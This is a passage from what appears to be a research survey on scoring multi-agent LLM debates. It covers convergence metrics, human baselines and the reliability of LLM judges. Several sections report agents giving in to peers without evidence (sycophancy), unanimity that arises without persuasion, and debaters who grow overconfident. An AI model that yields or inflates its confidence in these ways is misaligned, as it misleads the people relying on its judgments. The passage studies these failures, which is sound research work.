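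Entropy ignores the distance between stances. If a grader treats the five points of the scale as separate labels, the entropy of the congestion-charge debate stays at 1.58 bits when B moves from −2 to −1 in the second round, because all three stances still differ. The spread does change, so it suits graded stances better, while entropy suits answers with no natural order.

A grader could compare the agents' final texts instead of their stances. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two small Llama agents debate 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their views. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of their final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, although nobody had told them to agree. Reza interprets this as a strong tendency towards consensus. But the embeddings of a sentence and its negation can have a similarity above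 0.9, so two agents who disagree about the same topic might score nearly as high. A baseline from agents that kept opposite positions would make the figure easier to interpret.

### Engagement, responsiveness, influence and balance

Pitre and colleagues offer the fullest set of measures based on stances. Suppose $n$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and $x_a^t$ is the stance of agent $a$ in round $t$. An LLM judge reads the question and the earlier turns, then gives each message a reasoning score $q_a^t$ from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average distance that an agent moves between rounds, with poorly justified moves counting for less:

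$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{n(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\lvert x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\rvert$$

This is a separate measure from crux engagement.

Responsiveness asks whether an agent moved towards the others. If $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$ is the average stance of the other agents in the previous round, agent $a$ gets credit in round $t$ when

$$\lvert x_a^t - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\rvert < \lvert x_a^{t-1} - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}\rvert$$

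Pitre and colleagues weight these credits by the reasoning scores. The published formula gives the condition for a credit but not how to combine the credits, so the calculations below average them in the same way as engagement.

Influence asymmetry measures whether one agent dominates. Agent $a$ earns a credit each time another agent moves closer to the stance that $a$ held in the previous round, again weighted by the moving agent's reasoning score. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all the credits, then

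$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{a} p_a \log p_a}{\log n}$$

It is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when a single agent earns every credit.

Balance describes how the spread narrows. Let $\sigma_t$ be the spread in round $t$, $C_{\text{total}} = \sigma_1 - \sigma_T$ the total fall in the spread, and $C_{\max}$ the largest fall between two consecutive rounds. Let $V$ be the number of times the spread switches between falling and rising. Then

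$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first bracket is low when most of the convergence happens in one round, and the second is low when the agents repeatedly come together and move apart. For multiple-choice questions, Pitre and colleagues replace distances with changes of answer, and the spread with entropy.

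### The two debates compared

In the congestion-charge debate, the total fall in the spread is 1.633 and the largest single fall is 1.247, in round three. The spread never rises, so

$$\text{Balance} = 1 - \frac{1.247}{1.633} \approx 0.24$$

In the gradual variant, the total fall is 1.162 and the largest single fall is 0.431, which gives a balance of 0.63. The table also shows the other measures, calculated with every reasoning score set to 1. All these figures come from applying the formulas to the constructed debates, not from Pitre and colleagues' experiments.

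| Measure | Original debate | Gradual variant |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Responsiveness | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Influence asymmetry | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Balance | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Only balance favours the gradual variant. Engagement favours the original, because its agents move 5 points in total and those in the variant move 3. Low reasoning scores can reverse the engagement ranking. Suppose the judge gives B full marks in round two, when B explains why the charge has become easier to defend, but only 0.2 to each of the three turns in round three. Engagement in the original debate then falls to (1 + 0.2 × 4)/9, or 0.20. If the variant keeps full marks, the original scores lower whenever the judge gives those three turns less than 0.5 each. The engagement ranking therefore depends on the LLM judge's scores as well as on how far the agents move.

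A debate's length also affects its engagement score. Pitre and colleagues stopped their debates once the agents agreed. If A, B and C had stopped after round three, their engagement would be 5/6, or 0.83, because the average would no longer include a round in which nobody moved.

The asymmetry score is harder to defend. A proposed the compromise and both other agents adopted it, yet a score of 0.08 means influence was almost equal. A earns 3 credits, C earns 2 and B earns 1. C earns its credits mainly because its stance is 0, so A and B both move closer to it whenever they move towards the middle. In the gradual variant, C never changes its stance and earns the most credits. The formula compares numbers and doesn't include whose argument the others cited.

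This may affect comparisons between groups of different sizes. In debates about political questions, Pitre and colleagues found an average asymmetry of 0.34 with three agents and 0.16 with seven, and concluded that larger groups were less prone to domination. They may be right, but the asymmetry could also be lower because an agent that moves towards the centre gets closer to every agent on the far side, and a larger group usually has more agents there to share the credit for influencing it.

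Average balance in the political debates was 0.12 when all the agents used the same model and 0.20 when they used different ones. Groups that shared a model were also more satisfied with the result, and fewer of their agents would have preferred another final stance. Optimising for agents' satisfaction could therefore lead to more abrupt agreement.

### Debates in which nobody moves

The balance formula gives a surprisingly high score to a debate in which no one changes position. If A, B and C kept their opening stances for all four rounds, the total fall and the largest fall would both be 0. Their ratio would be 0 rather than undefined because of $\varepsilon$, and the balance would be 1, the highest score for any debate whose positions do not grow further apart.

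No debate that converges can match this. With four rounds, the spread can fall only three times, so at least a third of the total fall must happen in a single step. A converging debate can therefore have a balance of at most 0.67 with four rounds and 0.75 with five. A grader who ranked systems by balance alone would put stubborn agents above agents that persuaded one another at a perfectly steady pace.

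Steady polarisation gets the same balance score as steady convergence. If the spread falls from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.4/1.2 and balance is 0.67. If the spread instead rises from 0.4 to 1.6 in the same steps, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the ratio is still one third and balance is still 0.67. Sudden polarisation scores even higher. If the congestion-charge debate ran backwards, with three agents agreeing for two rounds and then splitting, its balance would be 1.

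Balance has no lower limit. If the spread falls sharply and then mostly recovers, the largest fall can be several times the total fall, which makes the first bracket negative. A few debates like this can greatly lower an average, so the low averages in the political debates don't prove that most of those debates collapsed in one round.

A grader can avoid most of these problems by reporting the total change in spread next to balance, and by calculating balance only for debates whose agents finish closer together than they started. Engagement also helps, since it is 0 when no agent changes position. But engagement doesn't show the direction of a change, and neither measure distinguishes a group that has converged from one whose members all reversed their position together.

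### Unanimity after one round

Experiments can measure how quickly real agents converge and how much the arguments contribute to it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. Each model first judged the code on its own. In each of three further rounds, it saw the other six models' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then judged again.

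On the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, 98.6% after two and 99.3% after three. When a judge changed its verdict in the first round and the other six had a majority view, it moved to that view 96.3% of the time. The accuracy of the panel's majority verdict barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

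Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed, comparing all versions on the same 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (first verdicts, before any second look) | 43.2% |
| Nothing from other judges, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
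| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Nearly 80% of the rise happened without any contact between the judges. Adding reasons to the verdicts increased the effect by only 4.3 percentage points over verdicts alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even random verdicts had some effect, as 89.5% of the judges' changes were towards whichever random majority they saw.

Without a control, a grader who relies on a stance path can therefore credit a debate for agreement that would have appeared anyway. For the congestion charge, the grader could ask a copy of each agent to reconsider after round two without showing it A's compromise. If the copies also moved to about +1, the compromise would explain little of the shift.

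Convergence made the panel's errors harder to spot. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, but at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously, so a user could no longer find doubtful cases by looking for dissent. Most judges who changed their minds probably became more accurate, since the majority was usually right. On a contested question, joining the majority can't be assumed to make a judge more accurate, because there is no known right answer to check the majority against.

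The study is a limited guide to policy debates. Code has a right answer, which can lead independent judges to agree when they look again. Several of the judges were small or older models, and cutting the reasons to 400 characters may have weakened them. Shu also had to leave out about half of the original 600 pieces of code, mostly because one model's replies were unreadable, and the excluded pieces were much more contested than the rest. A smaller test on mathematics problems did show a similar jump in unanimity, from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round.

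### Agreement in words and in answers

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, by Chen Qian, studies opinion questions, and its results look almost opposite. It uses 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Groups of two or three agents first answered independently, with no assigned side, and then replied to one another. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

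Each turn came with either a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other position and agree only for a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone. Qian then measured agreement in five ways, or layers.

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| How far the agent says it agrees with the message it is answering | "strongly agree" in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones |
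| How far an outside LLM judge thinks the reply agrees | the same label as the agent's own in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies |
| Whether the agent's answer to the survey question changes after a turn | a different option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns |
| How probable the agent's current option is as its next answer | 92.1% before and 95.5% after for Qwen; 96.3% and 96.9% for Inkling |
| Whether the final answer differs from the first | the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons |

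Instructions about tone changed the agents' messages far more than their answers. If a grader measured convergence by counting expressions of agreement, changing the prompt could make a consensual debate look quarrelsome even though the agents' answers stayed almost the same. Even without an instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with most of the messages they replied to. They labelled only 9 of 7,797 replies as strong disagreement.

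Under hostile instructions, agents in the two-member groups that mixed models leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% when all agents used the same model, but they changed their answers about as rarely. Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

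The few changes of answer occurred mostly when an agent faced disagreement and then strongly agreed with the objection. In these exchanges, the agent switched answers every time in the GPT-5.6 groups and 55% of the time in the mixed group, though these percentages are based on only 16 to 20 turns per group. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, the switch rate was at most 3.1%.

Agents that choose their own answers may begin with the same one, so a lack of convergence doesn't show that they resist changing their answers. In one of Qian's examples, both agents started out completely disagreeing with the claim that university matters more for boys, and the debate changed only their reasons. By contrast, Wan and colleagues assigned opposing answers at the start, and Shu's judges were split on most of the code. The studies are compatible if models seldom leave a position that their peers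 share but readily give up a minority one. To test this, researchers would need to report changes separately for agents that start in agreement and agents that don't.

### How human groups move

Comparing agents with people could show whether agents converge unusually quickly. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,832 people in the United States and put them in 708 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, then wrote a short public post and chatted with one other member for four minutes. They repeated the post and chat with each of the other two members, then privately rated the statement again.

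The researchers then built an agent to stand in for each participant, using the person's demographic details, first opinion and first post. They ran the conversations again with several models. For each group, they compared the spread of opinion before and after:

$$\Delta\sigma = \sigma_{\text{final}} - \sigma_{\text{first}}$$

A negative value means the group converged. The congestion-charge debate has a value of −1.63, the largest fall possible from its opening stances. The average change among the human groups was close to zero in both public posts and private ratings. The agents converged much more on both.

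Chuang and colleagues reduced the gap by training a small Llama model to reproduce the human participant's next message. Groups of the trained model converged much less, although the training did not explicitly target group behaviour. Rapid agreement therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers train a model, and need not be a fixed property of debates between models.

Comparison with the human groups tests how realistic a simulation is, but not how good the deliberation is. The comparison of spreads used seven topics with a scientific consensus, including whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality. A group that still disagrees about astrology after half an hour hasn't clearly deliberated better than one that reaches agreement. The people also talked briefly in pairs and had no decision to make, whereas agents in many debate systems are instructed to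 find a shared position.

### Predictable changes of mind

Probability theory offers a standard that needs neither an answer key nor a human baseline. A rational agent should not be able to predict the direction in which it will next change its mind. If B expects to be more favourable to the charge after hearing A, B already has a reason to be more favourable now. Formally, if $p_t$ is the probability that an agent gives to a claim after round $t$, then

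$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{what the agent knows after round } t] = p_t$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. An agent can expect to change its mind, but the possible rises and falls must cancel out on average. The expected-fall test for a crux used this property to work out how likely each agent thought the early buses were.

One debate can't show whether an agent meets this standard, because B may have met an unexpectedly good argument. Repeating the same debate doesn't help much, since A would have the same argument each time. A grader needs many debates on different questions. Suppose B starts 100 of them with a probability of 0.30. If it ends at 0.65 in 22 debates and at 0.20 in the other 78, its average probability stays at about 0.30. If it ends at 0.65 in 80 debates and at 0.20 in the other 20, the average rises to 0.56, and anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted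 the shift.

With agents that start from various probabilities, the grader can check whether the current probability predicts the next change:

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = \alpha + \beta\,p_t + \text{error}$$

For a rational and well-calibrated agent, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should both be close to zero. A positive $\beta$ means agents that already favour a claim tend to move further in its favour than agents that doubt it. A habit of retreating to the middle would produce a negative $\beta$.

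The test should use probabilities rather than stances. An agent at −2 on the five-point scale can only stay there or move up, so the average change from −2 will be positive if any agents move. Many policy stances also depend on values, and there may be no claim to assign a probability to. Passing the test proves little on its own, because an agent that never changes its mind also passes.

Debaters that compete to win can become increasingly overconfident during a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to about 100%, but their sum averaged 167% by the end. In 61.7% of the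 debates, both sides put their own chance at 75% or higher.

The models might have had good reason to expect to beat a particular opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. Both copies could justify only 50% confidence in winning, but average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told both copies that they had exactly a 50% chance, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

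A debater can be confident of winning without believing in the policy it defends, and one with an assigned side may treat optimism as part of the role. The ten models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the pattern complicates the idea that agents are simply too agreeable. In the cooperative discussions described above, agents' stances usually converged, while these competing debaters each grew more confident of winning. In both settings, an observer could predict the shift from the format alone.

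### Sycophancy and persuasion

Suppose A had said in round three, "The city can lease buses and start an early service a month before the charge begins." This would answer B's objection, and B might reasonably move from −1 to +1. If A and C also moved to +1, the stance path would be identical to the original, with the same balance of 0.24. A single answer to a good crux should often produce a sudden change, so a low balance may mean either that the agents gave way too easily or that one of them found a decisive argument.

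*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task in the debate. It measures the effects of sycophancy with a disagreement collapse rate. This is the share of debates that do not end with every agent correct, counting only debates that begin with disagreement and at least one correct agent. On a set of difficult exam questions, the rate was 62.7% for two copies of Qwen3-32B and 31.7% for three.

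This measure requires correct answers, so it can't be used on the congestion charge. It also counts a debate that ends in disagreement as a collapse, which would be a strange way to describe A and B if they honestly still disagreed on a question of values.

Their other measure doesn't require a known right answer. An LLM judge compares an agent's new answer with what the other agents wrote in the previous round and rates it from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). B's reply in round three, which repeats A's proposal and calls it reasonable, would presumably score close to 100. But an agent that gives in for the sake of harmony can still write new reasons for its answer, and the judge would rate that as independent reasoning.

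Yao and colleagues also varied the instructions on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst and mixed groups did best. Some willingness to agree is useful because an agent that never yields can't learn from a correct peer.

A grader who has the transcript can also measure the share of movement that comes with a reason. In the original debate, the agents move 5 points in total. B gives a reason for its one-point move in round two, that the revenue might pay for buses, but the other 4 points come with only the words "balanced", "reasonable" and "fair". The share is therefore 1/5, or 0.20. If A had offered to lease buses and B had cited the offer, B's two points in round three would also count, and the share would rise to 0.60, while balance would stay the same.

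An agent's stated reason may not be what changed its position, so the strongest check is an experiment. The grader could run many copies of B from the end of round two and show some of them A's full turn, some only A's new stance, and some an unrelated message of the same length. Suppose 70% of the copies move to +1 after the full turn, 65% after the stance alone, and 30% after the unrelated message. A's argument would then account for only 5 points of the change, and most of the rest would be deference to A's position.

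### Stated stance and belief

Even this experiment records only what B states. Human participants can hide an opinion from the group and reveal it in a private survey, which is why Chuang and colleagues collected both public and private opinions. It isn't clear that a language model has a settled opinion behind its answer, but a grader can ask the question in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

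Qian's probability readings are an example. Besides asking which options the agents chose, Qian measured how strongly two of the models still endorsed the text of their earlier position, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model rated its text once after reading the other agent's real argument and once after reading neutral filler of about the same length. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's ratings barely differed. Qwen's chosen option stayed almost certain throughout, so a stance path would be flat even though the argument had weakened Qwen's support for its reasons.

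Asking an agent for its stance may itself fix that stance. Qwen assigned the option it eventually chose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated any answer, and 93.0% once its answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the figures were 77.7% and 98.7%. Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer, not to the debate. A, B and C state their stances publicly after every turn, so some of their consistency may come from the scoring procedure. Asking a separate copy of each agent, and keeping its reply out of the transcript, would reduce this effect.

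An agent's stance may also depend on instructions, including those given to another participant. Reza gave two agents contrarian roles, and their final positions were much more alike when the moderator was told to build consensus than when it was neutral. A published trajectory should therefore come with the full prompts.

### How much convergence to expect

Nobody knows how much positions should converge on a contested question. Human groups hardly converge, but that may reflect stubbornness or a lack of time. The martingale standard rules out predictable drift but doesn't specify how far apart two reasonable agents should end up. Balance favors gradual change, although deliberative theory doesn't require good reasons to come up at an even pace.

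Convergence is hard to measure partly because a single stance combines questions on which agents should converge with others on which they need not. If a city official produced a signed contract with a bus company, A and B should both become nearly certain that early buses would run before the charge begins, and a large remaining gap would need explaining. But they could continue to disagree about how much hardship is acceptable without that gap needing an explanation.

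A grader can allow for this by asking the agents for a separate position on each crux. Suppose A and B end with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 that the buses will come first, but still weigh the hardship differently and finish at +2 and −1 on the charge. Their overall positions would look as divided as in round two. From the separate positions, the council could see that the factual dispute was over and that the choice now depended on how much weight to give the early-shift workers.

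## Whether process scores measure what they claim to

The original congestion-charge debate has a balance of 0.24, and anyone who applies the formula to the same stances will get the same number. But we can't learn from the formula whether a low balance is a sign of premature convergence, or whether debates with a higher balance are better. These are questions of construct validity, which researchers can test in three main ways.

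In a break test, researchers damage one property of a debate and check whether the matching score falls more than the others. In a preference test, they ask people which of two debates is better and check whether that debate also scores higher. In a correctness test, they run debates on questions with known answers and check whether higher-scoring debates reach the right answer more often. The correctness test matters most on the instrumental view of process, and the other two matter more on the procedural view.

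Pitre and colleagues ran all three tests on engagement, responsiveness, influence asymmetry and balance. Their study covers the convergence trajectory but not the other three measures applied to the congestion-charge debate, which are crux engagement, repetition and claim retention.

### Breaking one property at a time

For the break test, Pitre and colleagues prompted GPT-4o agents to misbehave in debates about politics, and read the agents' answers to confirm that the prompts had worked. The table shows each score's loss as a fraction of its normal value, $(M - M')/|M|$, where $M$ is the score in an ordinary debate and $M'$ is the score after the break. Influence asymmetry is inverted so that a higher score means more equal influence.

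| What the prompt made agents do | Engagement | Responsiveness | Influence asymmetry (inverted) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to change position | **0.81** | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Ignore one another | 0.21 | **0.79** | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Let one agent dominate | 0.26 | 0.34 | **0.83** | 0.29 |
| Agree too early | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | **0.76** |
| Agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
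| Flip between positions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Each of the first four prompts lowered its corresponding score by 0.76 to 0.83 and the other scores by at most 0.34, so the four scores don't all measure the same general quality.

This test is easy to pass because the prompts nearly restate the formulas. Engagement is the distance agents move, so it had to fall when a prompt told them not to move. A word count would also fall if a prompt told agents to write less, but that wouldn't make it a measure of debate quality. The prompt against changing position seems to have worked only partly. If no agent had moved, engagement would have fallen to zero and balance would have risen to 1, but balance fell.

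The row for agreement without evidence is more informative, because none of the formulas includes sycophancy. Sycophantic agents presumably change position often, so much of the fall in engagement probably came from the LLM judge, which gave their reasoning low scores. If the agents had written a plausible reason for every concession, their engagement scores might have fallen much less. Flipping between positions lowered engagement by a similar amount, so a grader needs the other scores to find the cause of low engagement.

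Graders could easily run break tests on the other three measures by editing a transcript. In the congestion-charge debate, deleting the claim about shops from the joint position should lower raw retention from 3/8 to 2/8 and leave crux engagement and balance unchanged. Repetition would fall slightly, from 12/24 to 11/23, because the deleted sentence restates an earlier claim.

A harder test would have A write a fluent reply in round three that mentions the early shift but doesn't explain how those workers would travel. This is the kind of failure a grader most needs to catch. The strict crux engagement score should stay at 1/9, and an LLM judge that raises it to 2/9 is giving credit for a reply that only looks like an answer.

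### Asking people which debate is better

For the preference test, Pitre and colleagues drew 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics. Three annotators read each pair in random order and chose the debate with the better deliberation, and the majority choice became the label. The table shows how often each signal matched the label, across groups of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a mixture of models. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

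| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 49–53% | 48–52% |
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| LLM judge | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Agents' satisfaction with the result | 62–66% | 59–65% |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Influence asymmetry (inverted) | 70–76% | 65–70% |
| Average of the four process measures | 72–75% | 70–74% |

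With 60 pairs, a result near 73% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so any single comparison is fairly weak evidence on its own. But the average of the process measures beat the LLM judge by 11 to 14 points in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Averaging didn't always help, though. On city planning, inverted influence asymmetry alone did slightly better than the average for GPT-4o and for the mixed groups.

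The instructions to annotators are a more serious problem than the sample size. Pitre and colleagues told them to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to the properties the formulas are meant to capture. The result shows that formulas based largely on stances can approximate a human reading of those properties, but not that people care about them when nobody tells them to. The comparison with the LLM judge is fair only if the judge received the same criteria. To find out what readers value, researchers could give a second group no criteria and ask which debate would better prepare a city council to decide.

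The annotators agreed with one another much more often than the formulas matched their choices. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.73, so if they chose the first and second debates equally often, any two of them picked the same debate in more than 85% of cases. The average process score matched the annotators' choices in 70 to 75% of cases.

Three of the four formulas also contain an LLM judge's reasoning score, so the table doesn't simply compare formulas with a judge. Only balance uses stances alone, and it still beat the LLM judge by 6 to 12 points, which is the study's clearest evidence that a trajectory contains something readers notice. The result is a little surprising because balance gives full marks to a debate in which nobody changes stance, but the sample may have contained few such debates.

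### Checking the scores against known answers

For the correctness test, Pitre and colleagues sampled 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The agents had complementary roles, such as skeptic, verifier and synthesizer. If the agents still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the final answer.

The average process score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the LLM judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.67. The correlation is therefore probably real, but too weak to infer from a high score that a particular answer is right.

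Easy questions complicate the result because debates stopped as soon as the agents agreed. If all the agents gave the right answer in the first round, they had no reason to change it and no later round to change it in. The engagement formula divides by the number of rounds after the first, which is zero for these debates, so their score is undefined. Scoring them as zero or leaving them out could change the correlation a good deal.

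Pitre and colleagues also looked separately at debates in which most agents began with a wrong answer. Debates with high process scores reached the right answer in 74% of these cases, and debates with low scores in 40%. Part of this gap is built into the measures, so it supports grading process less strongly than it appears to. Engagement counts the times agents change their answers, and responsiveness requires such changes, so a debate in which nobody switches will score low on both. It will also almost never recover from a wrong majority. Comparing debates with the same number of switches would be more informative, because it would show whether the higher-scoring ones switched to the right answer more often.

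The strength of the models could explain some of the rest. The small Qwen model scored below GPT-4o on every process measure, and smaller models also tend to answer less accurately. If the 74% and 40% combine results from all the models, the high-scoring group will contain more debates between strong models. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

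Accuracy rose as each process score went from low to moderate, but for several scores it then leveled off or fell. Pitre and colleagues suggest that excessive updating or forced balance can do harm. Researchers can see where accuracy peaks on exam questions and aim for that range. They can't do this for the congestion charge question because it has no known right answer, so a grader wouldn't know whether a rise in engagement from 0.4 to 0.6 was an improvement.

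These results may not apply to policy questions, because all the agents should converge on an exam question's one answer, while A and B may have good reasons to still disagree at the end of a policy debate. The study compared scores with preferences on policy questions and with correctness on exam questions, so it doesn't show that the debates people prefer also reach better conclusions. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may debate differently. Pitre and colleagues warn that the measures don't guarantee that an outcome is correct, unbiased or safe to use for real decisions.

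Past policies could provide a test much closer to the intended use than an exam. Researchers could describe congestion charges that other cities introduced, leave out the results, and have agents debate whether traffic would fall. They would need cases that the models hadn't already learned about in training. This would test only the forecasting part of the question.

### Reasoning scores and accuracy in other studies

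Several other studies have tested whether arguments that score well lead to correct answers. Ji had agents judge whether evidence supported a claim, then scored 3,000 of their arguments with eight automatic measures of reasoning. Coherence had the strongest positive correlation with a correct verdict, at only 0.19, followed by faithfulness to the evidence at 0.16. Depth and hedging had no detectable relationship with correctness. Ji could not report a correlation for the repetition score, presumably because it hardly varied.

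These correlations are much weaker than those for MMLU-Pro, but Ji scored single arguments, while Pitre and colleagues scored how positions changed over a whole exchange. Evidence that one kind of process score is valid therefore provides little support for another, and the results for balance don't establish that scores for crux engagement or claim retention are valid.

Wu and colleagues found a much stronger relationship when they measured whether agents followed sound arguments. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rated each argument's soundness from 1 to 4. Agents that updated in line with highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while the rate was usually below 55% for agents that didn't. This is close to what a good measure of crux engagement should capture, because it depends on both the quality of the argument and the agent's response.

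But a model that can recognise a sound argument about a logic puzzle may also be able to solve the puzzle, so its process scores may partly depend on knowing the answer. A judge of the congestion-charge debate has no known answer to use. Wu and colleagues accept this limit, and write that other criteria may be necessary where evidence is ambiguous or subjective.

Debates with more argument can be less accurate. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026), agents debated what score to give each of 72 essays and matched the reference score exactly on only 20. In the accurate debates, agents tended to connect features of the essay to the scoring criteria. In the inaccurate ones, proposals, challenges and responses were more strongly linked, and agents often argued about scores without referring to the criteria. The two groups differed by 1.19 standard deviations on the main dimension of the analysis,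 but that figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose this dimension to separate the groups as well as possible and then tested for a difference on the same essays. Essays that are hard to score may also provoke more argument. Still, the finding supports requiring replies to answer the other side's reason, because a score that only counts challenges and replies could reward inaccurate debates.

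*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) aims to test directly whether an LLM judge's scores for debate reasoning track final accuracy. The judge rates each agent on whether it followed its instructions, justified its claims and used specific evidence. Keramati and colleagues plan to compare these ratings with accuracy on essays, mathematics and factual questions. So far, they report only how the ratings for essays relate to the debater's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words.

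The average correlation between confidence and ratings was 0.335 for the agent that argued in favour of the essay and 0.177 for the one that criticised it. Both figures use the strongest of many possible measures of confidence, so the correlations look stronger than they would with a measure chosen in advance. They also don't settle the original question, because an agent can be confident, well rated and wrong. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) examines similar essay debates and explicitly excludes final accuracy from its scope.

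### The reliability of LLM judges

Most process scores for a long transcript will depend on an LLM judge for at least one step, such as extracting claims, matching them, finding cruxes or rating reasoning. The judge's reliability varies a lot between these tasks. In Wan and colleagues' study of disappearing facts, for example, the labels for stances were much more reliable than those for critical facts. Someone who uses one judge for every task therefore can't assume that it will do well on one because it did well on another.

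*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of LLM and human ratings of debate speeches. It uses 631 speeches on 76 topics. Each speech was rated by 15 experienced annotators, who scored it from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. When the researchers replaced one member of a pair of annotators with an LLM, the best models agreed with the remaining annotator about as well as another person did. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Larger models were generally better, but some advanced ones, including OpenAI's o3, did poorly.

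Strong judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-generated speeches. One 72-billion-parameter model gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches generated by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. A judge like this can help compare two debates, but a fixed pass mark based on human ratings would be misleading. The study also provides little evidence of how well judges recognise an answer to an objection, because opening speeches don't reply to anyone.

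A difference in strictness between judges changes the engagement score. Suppose one judge gives every turn in the congestion-charge debate a reasoning score of 0.8 and another gives every turn 0.6. Engagement would be 0.44 with the lenient judge and 0.33 with the strict one, even though the agents moved by the same amount. Researchers should therefore name the judge when they publish a score, and use the same judge for all the debates they compare.

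Upgrading the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive versions of MiniMax M2. Only one upgrade from one model to the next gave a robust gain, the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 4 billion parameters. Stronger judges were less biased towards long answers and answers in certain positions, but some bias remained. Asking the same judge several times added little when it tended to repeat the same mistakes.

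The length of the transcript and which sides it includes can also affect the judge. In *MADRAG* (2026), an LLM judge scored essays after reading a debate about their strengths and weaknesses. Adding a second round sharply reduced its agreement with the reference scores, and showing it only the critic's side left almost no agreement. The congestion-charge debate has four rounds, so a judge that reads it all at once might do worse than one that checks each turn separately. A grader could test this by giving the judge the same turn with and without the rest of the transcript.

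Good results on a small sample can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge of code quality. Its developers adjusted the prompt on 15 examples until the judge matched the human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the labels on all 54 examples. If its answers on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the labels for those 39 came from a model calibrated on human labels. Some of the drop may therefore reflect errors in the labels. Either way, a grader should check the judge on transcripts that were not used to write its prompt.

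### How the measures pull against one another

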